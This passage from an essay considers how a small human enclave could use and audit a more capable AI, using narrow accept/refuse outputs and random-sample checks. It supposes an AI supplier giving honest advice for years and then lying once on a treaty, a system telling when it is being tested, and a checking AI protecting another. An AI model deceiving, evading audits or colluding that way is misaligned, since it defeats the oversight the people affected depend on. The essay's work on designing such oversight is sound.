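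A weaker adviser would still be useful. It could compare drafts, find contradictions and check factual claims as quickly as the other side made them. It would help less against a clause whose effects nobody in the enclave could foresee, though an end date would limit the damage.

The enclave might also be allowed to use an AI as advanced as those outside without owning one. Suppose the jointly owned system reads a draft treaty of 200 clauses in a sealed facility and may answer only by marking each clause "accept" or "refuse". Its answer is 200 bits (25 bytes), about as much information as 25 typed letters and far too little to describe a weapon. A thousand such sessions could release 25,000 letters, or roughly 4,000 words, so the owners would have to limit how often the enclave could use the system.

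The residents would learn which clauses to refuse but not why, which would make the decision uncomfortable. They could use the marks to decide where to press for simpler wording or a trial period. They would also need reason to believe the system was working for them.

### Whether a small community could audit a stronger AI

Baruch would probably have said that an enclave with weak AI and a few dozen experts could not detect misuse of AI. He argued that the Atomic Development Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it would not understand misuse well enough to detect it. Such an enclave would be very far from leading the world in knowledge of AI.

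An enclave could often check an answer without understanding the system that produced it. Anyone can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them, however hard the factors were to find. Doctors can test a drug they couldn't have invented by giving it to half of a group of volunteers and comparing the results. Such tests take time and can miss slow or rare side effects, but they don't require the doctors to trust the supplier's explanation.

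Sampling can also catch a supplier that cheats often. If 1 percent of a system's answers are bad and auditors check 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only one answer in 100,000 is bad, the same audit has about a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. A supplier that wanted to mislead the enclave could give honest medical advice for decades and then lie once about a treaty. These figures hold only if auditors can recognize a bad answer and the system cannot tell when they are testing it.

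Several enclaves could share auditors, which would help with the shortage of experts but not with the difference in ability. They could also ask a second AI to check the first, but that would work only if the second had no reason to protect the first. The enclaves might not find such a system in a world run by closely allied AI systems.

An enclave could audit much of its imported medicine and engineering quite well, but not political advice that it would follow only once. For such decisions, it would be safer with terms that its own people understand and can later reverse, even if a stronger AI could negotiate better ones.
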